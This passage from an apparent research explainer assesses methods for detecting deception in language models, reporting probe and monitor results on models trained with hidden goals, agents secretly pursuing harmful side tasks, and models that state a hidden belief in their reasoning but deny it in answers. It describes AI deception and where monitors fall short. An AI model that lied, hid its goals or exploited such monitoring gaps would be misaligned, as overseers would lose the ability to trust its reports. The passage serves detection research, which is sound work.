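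Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. A simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", did about as well. Its median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The probes also did well at detecting agents that secretly worked on a harmful side task, with an AUC of 0.987 compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The instruction could matter here too, because the researchers told the agents to pursue the side task. The text monitors didn't have access to the agent's system prompt, while the probes used activations that may reflect it. But the negatives include steps where the agent had received the instruction and hadn't yet started on the side task, which limits how much a probe could gain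 by detecting the instruction alone.

### Whether the model is lying at all

Researchers can remove the degree shortcut from a link prediction benchmark by choosing different negatives. Removing the instruction from a deception test is harder, because they then need another way to make the model lie.

Labels are also less certain in deception tests than in link prediction, where hidden edges come from the original data and the main doubt concerns the unlinked pairs. In a deception test, the positives are doubtful too, because a model told to play a liar may only be acting, and a model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial or may repeat it without any belief.

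Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. One had been trained to secretly believe that the user was female, but it assumed the user was male in 23% of the tests where gender mattered.

They therefore trained 13 new models that state their hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. For the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design, AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The larger fall in accuracy suggests that the threshold for flagging a lie was also wrong for the new models. *Telling FIBS* takes seven of its eight hidden-goal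 models from this set, and its higher AUCs suggest that better training data and probes can recover much of the signal.

Verifying the beliefs created a new selection effect. Cooney and colleagues kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which favours any detector that reads the reasoning. A language model that read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which they warn is partly a result of their filter. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning. Their probes did not use the reasoning, but the filter still excludes lies that the reasoning does not reveal, which are the ones a developer would most need a probe to catch.
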